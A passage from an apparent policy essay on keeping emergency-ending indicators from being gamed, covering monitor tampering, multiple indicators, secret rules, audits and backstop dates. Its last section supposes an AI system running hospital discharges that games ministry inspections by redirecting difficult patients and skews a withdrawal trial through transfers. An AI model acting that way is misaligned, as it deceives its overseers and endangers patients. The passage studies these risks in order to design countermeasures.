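Automation also doesn't stop a city from cleaning only the air near its monitors. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that used satellite data to measure pollution between monitors. After automation, pollution within 3 kilometers of a monitor was 3.2 percent lower than in unmonitored areas, while the effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero.

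In an epidemic, laboratories could send each result straight to the national agency. This would have prevented the delays that investigators alleged in Sicily, but it would not stop a region from testing fewer people.

### Several indicators at once

A rule that uses several indicators is harder to game because a cheat has to manipulate more numbers. In UnHerd, Chivers recommended using several indicators as a less troublesome remedy than secrecy. How much this helps depends on whether one indicator can fail without the others failing too.

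Suppose an emergency ends when four indicators all read "safe", and each wrongly reads "safe" 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong together only 0.01 percent of the time. If they share a source, that figure can be as high as 10 percent, the same as for a single indicator. Requiring all four also makes it more likely that an emergency continues when it should end. If each indicator wrongly reads "unsafe" 10 percent of the time, independently, this happens 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

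Washington State's four metrics came from roughly two sources. Cases and positivity depended on tests, and admissions and intensive-care occupancy depended on hospitals. The table compares four independent indicators with two pairs whose members are always right or wrong together.

| Indicators that must read "safe" | Ends wrongly, independent | Continues wrongly, independent | Ends wrongly, two pairs | Continues wrongly, two pairs |
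|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.01% | 34% | 1% | 19% |
| Any three | 0.4% | 5% | 1% | 19% |
| Any two | 5% | 0.4% | 19% | 1% |

When Governor Inslee began requiring only three of the four metrics instead of all four, he made wrongful delays in reopening much rarer if the metrics' errors were independent. If the metrics formed two pairs whose errors always occurred together, the change would have made no difference, because one failed pair would block reopening under either rule. Real metrics fall somewhere between these two cases.

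A wrongful delay may also be short. If the state checks every week and the errors are independent from week to week, the all-four rule delays the end by about half a week on average. But a lasting error, such as a wrong bed count, delays the end until somebody corrects it.

Adding indicators from the same office does little to prevent gaming, because one action can change several of them. The health office in the earlier testing example met both of its limits just by changing whom it tested. A designer should therefore choose indicators based on who controls them. Officials can still drop any indicator that prevents the result they want.

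### Secret indicators

The people who test and report can't aim for a number if they don't know which one matters. Chivers suggested that a government with enough public trust might hide its lockdown metrics and release everything after six months, though he thought the loss of transparency might outweigh the benefit. Manheim adds that secrecy can make a metric seem unfair, and that the law sometimes requires openness.

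Economic theory gives limited support for secrecy. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and an employer who doesn't. Under an open pay rule, the worker neglects the harder task. If the employer announces two possible rules and picks one at random afterward, a cautious worker puts effort into both tasks. Similarly, a region that didn't know whether cases or admissions would decide its reopening would have to work on both.

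The method fails if the worker doesn't mind risk, and it costs more because cautious workers want higher pay for an uncertain reward. People may also try to work out a hidden rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this for automated decisions such as credit scores, and derives a condition under which hiding the rule makes decisions less accurate than publishing it.

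California hid part of an end condition in the winter of 2020–21. A region came under a stay-at-home order when fewer than 15 percent of its intensive-care beds were available. It could leave after at least three weeks if the state projected that 15 percent or more would be available four weeks later. The public could see current capacity but not the projections. *It's a secret* (Thompson, 2021) reports that officials told the Associated Press the measurements were so complex that they would confuse and might mislead people. The officials didn't mention gaming, so the case is poor evidence on whether secrecy prevents it, but it does show some of the drawbacks of secrecy.

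In mid-January the state lifted the order in Greater Sacramento while the published capacity was below 10 percent. The epidemiologist George Rutherford asked, "What happened to the 15%?" San Bernardino County's officials had never seen the models. Restaurants scrambled to rehire staff and order food.

The state released the projections on January 25, after experts, a public-access group and a business group had objected, according to The Journal's *California reveals data used to lift stay-at-home order* (2021). KQED's *California Reveals Secret Formula Used to Lift Stay-at-Home Order* reported that the health secretary, Mark Ghaly, gave a new reason for the delay the next day, saying his team had wanted to make sure the testing numbers were solid.

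The figures for Greater Sacramento appear in the state health department's own account, CDPH's *Regional-Stay-at-Home-Order-Data-Projections ICU Data*.

| Date of projection | Beds available at the start | Projected for about four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | 19.7% | 25.9% |
| January 7 | 13.6% | 13.8% |
| January 11 | 19.9% | 19.2% |
| January 14 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| January 21 | 15.9% | 24.0% |

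The state distrusted the January 4 result because few people had taken tests over the holidays. The January 11 run was the first to use revised bed counts from hospitals, and the starting figure rose in every region. Sacramento passed and the state lifted the order, but by January 14 the projection was below 15 percent again.

Regions entered the order based on the public figure but left it based on the projection, which also measured free beds differently. The public figure included a deduction of half a percentage point for every point by which COVID-19 patients' share of intensive care patients exceeded 30 percent. The published formula for the projection has no such deduction, which probably explains much of the gap between the 19.9 percent in the table and the public figure of under 10 percent.

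Nothing suggests that the state was trying to reopen early. The old bed counts were incomplete, and when Southern California's projection reached 22.2 percent on January 21, officials waited four more days in case low testing had produced a false drop in cases. But if they had published the projections as they made them, someone could have asked whether Sacramento would have passed with the old bed counts.

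Outsiders may also be unable to tell a secret rule from no rule. Thompson reports that when a judge ordered Los Angeles County to provide the data behind its ban on restaurant dining, the county acknowledged that none existed. Secrecy gives the most freedom to the officials who know the rule, who often want a particular answer. A government could reduce this problem by giving a sealed copy of the rule to a court or auditor before the first reading.

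### Frozen definitions

A government can fix and publish the details before anyone knows whom they will favor, including what counts as a case, which beds belong in the denominator, how to round and how long to wait for late reports. It can also publish a procedure for changing them, including who must approve a change and what reasons officials must give. A new definition might take effect only after four weeks, with both versions published in the meantime. Sturgis notes that frequent changes of method in surveys likewise make it hard to tell a real change from an artificial one.

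Delaying changes to an end condition also makes mistakes last longer. Osaka's faulty ratio of untraced cases would have gone on producing false alarms for another month. Letting changes that make it harder to end the emergency take effect at once would help an official who wants to keep the powers, so it seems better to delay changes in both directions unless an outside body agrees to speed them up.

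A frozen definition can still change its meaning, as England's case counts did when testing found twice the share of infections. The rule could allow for this with a formula set in advance:

*T*(new) = *T*(old) × *d*(new) / *d*(old),

where *d* is the detection rate. A threshold of 50 cases at 28.3 percent detection becomes 102 at 57.6 percent. This moves the argument from the threshold to the estimate of *d*, so it needs a survey that the officials don't control. It also needs quick results, whereas Eales and colleagues made their estimates after the surveys had ended.

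### Audits and penalties

Automated monitors still need someone to check them. In early 2016 a man in Xi'an kept a key to an air-monitoring station and memorized its password. He and others stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers, and two of them deleted surveillance footage. On the evening of March 5 the station's PM10 reading fell by 41 percent in three hours, while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14 percent. The national monitoring center found the low figures in an audit, and a court sent five people to prison for 15 to 22 months, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. One of them, sentenced to 19 months, argued that he had merely acquiesced, but he had known about the yarn and asked for a lower pollution index.

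The auditors could compare stations with their neighbors. But a county's case rate can differ from its neighbors' without any manipulation, so an auditor would have to check the official count against laboratory records.

Random audits are much better at catching repeated fraud than a single false report. If auditors check 5 percent of reports and always recognize a false one, someone who falsifies 40 reports has an 87 percent chance of being caught, while someone who falsifies one has a 5 percent chance. Gaming an end condition may take only one false report, in the week that decides whether the condition is met. Auditors should therefore check every reading that would end the measure, as well as a random sample of the rest.

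Penalties can't stop lawful gaming, such as testing less. If they also punish honest mistakes, staff have a reason to hide errors. The auditor also needs independence and control over what it publishes, which METR only partly had at Anthropic.

### Backstop dates and renewal by vote

A backstop date ends a measure on a set day, whatever the indicator's value, unless a legislature votes to renew it. An official who wants to keep the powers gains less from keeping the number high, because the number alone can't extend them past that date. Like any fixed date, a backstop may fall at a bad time, and the legislature may be divided or away when it does.

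The main weakness is routine renewal. El Salvador renewed its emergency 57 times in a row. If each renewal had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of all 57 passing, so the real chance of any one renewal failing was probably below 5 percent.

Some constitutions require a larger majority for later extensions. In South Africa, a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, and later extensions need 60 percent. That rule wouldn't have prevented El Salvador's extensions, because the governing party has held more than 60 percent of the seats throughout the emergency. It also didn't limit South Africa's COVID-19 measures, because the government declared a state of disaster under a different law, which let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote.

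A legislature could require the government to state before each renewal vote what the indicator shows, what it would probably show without the measure, and what result would justify ending the measure. Members could still ignore these statements, but voters could compare them from one renewal to the next.

### Rules that prompt a decision

Crossing a threshold can require officials to review a policy without requiring them to change it. Osaka's lights and the Bank of England's 7 percent unemployment threshold worked roughly this way, as did California's 15 percent threshold in practice. A region that gets its number across the threshold then receives a review instead of an automatic reopening, and reviewers can ask why testing fell that week. They can also catch honest errors, as California's officials tried to do with Southern California's sudden drop in cases.

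The drawback of a rule that only prompts a decision is that the official may never decide to stop. If the measure instead ends 14 days after the indicator meets the threshold unless the official publishes reasons to continue, doing nothing ends the emergency rather than prolonging it. Nobody seems to have compared how much gaming occurs under automatic rules and under rules that only prompt a decision.

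### When an AI system holds the powers

Before a ministry ends the powers of an AI system like the one that ran the hospital's discharges, it needs data the system can't alter and an estimate of how full the wards would be without the system. No government appears to have tried either for an emergency power of this kind.

Staff from another hospital could count full beds by hand, so that the system can't change the result by altering a database. The system might still influence what they find, which is harder to prevent. Chinese cities cut pollution near the monitors, and a system that knew which hospitals the ministry would inspect could similarly send its most difficult patients elsewhere. The ministry can prevent this by choosing the hospitals at random immediately before each count.

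To estimate the counterfactual level, the ministry has to switch the system off in some hospitals. Suppose it oversees 20 hospitals like the one in the earlier example, with 100 beds and 19 admissions a day, and switches the system off for two weeks in ten of them, chosen at random. If every patient is equally likely to leave on any given day, occupancy moves about 94 percent of the way to its new level in that time.

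The ministry then has to distinguish an average stay of 5.0 days from one of 4.4 days. If stays have a standard deviation of 5 days, a trial with about 1,100 patients in each group would detect the difference four times in five. Ten hospitals admit that many in six days, but a single hospital would need 57 days. The ministry would need more patients if the hospitals differed much from one another.

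A hospital without the system could become overcrowded. If patients arrive at random, it would need more than its 100 beds on about 28 percent of days, compared with about 4 percent with the system. Some patients would wait in corridors or ambulances, and some might die. At 17 admissions a day, a hospital without the system would run out of beds on about 5 percent of days, so the ministry should wait for a quieter period and keep beds free nearby. A result from a quieter period may be less reliable for a busy winter.

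The trial could proceed in stages:

1. Staff plan discharges on paper while the system stays in charge, and the ministry compares the two sets of plans.
2. Two or three hospitals run without the system on weekdays, and a doctor can restore it if occupancy passes a set limit.
3. The ministry draws ten hospitals by lot for the two-week trial.
4. If they cope, it withdraws the system from the rest in waves, using hospitals that still have it for comparison.

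Greenstone and colleagues used similar waves to compare cities that had automated with cities that hadn't yet. Some Chinese cities could choose an early date, which made the comparison less reliable. A lottery avoids that problem. A hospital that has to restore the system early must stay in the results, because otherwise the trial would leave out the places that coped worst.

People and systems can game a trial too. Staff who want the system removed may work unusually hard for two weeks, and a system that still runs the neighboring hospitals could transfer patients to the trial hospitals. The ministry should log every transfer and keep the trial going long enough for the extra effort to fade.

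Some powers are too dangerous to withdraw completely. If an AI system defends computer networks and the government switches it off in one district, attackers may learn which one, and a break-in there could spread. The government could instead let the system keep monitoring the networks and issuing warnings while people decide what to block. That would show how well people can respond to attacks with the system's warnings, but not how they would manage without them.
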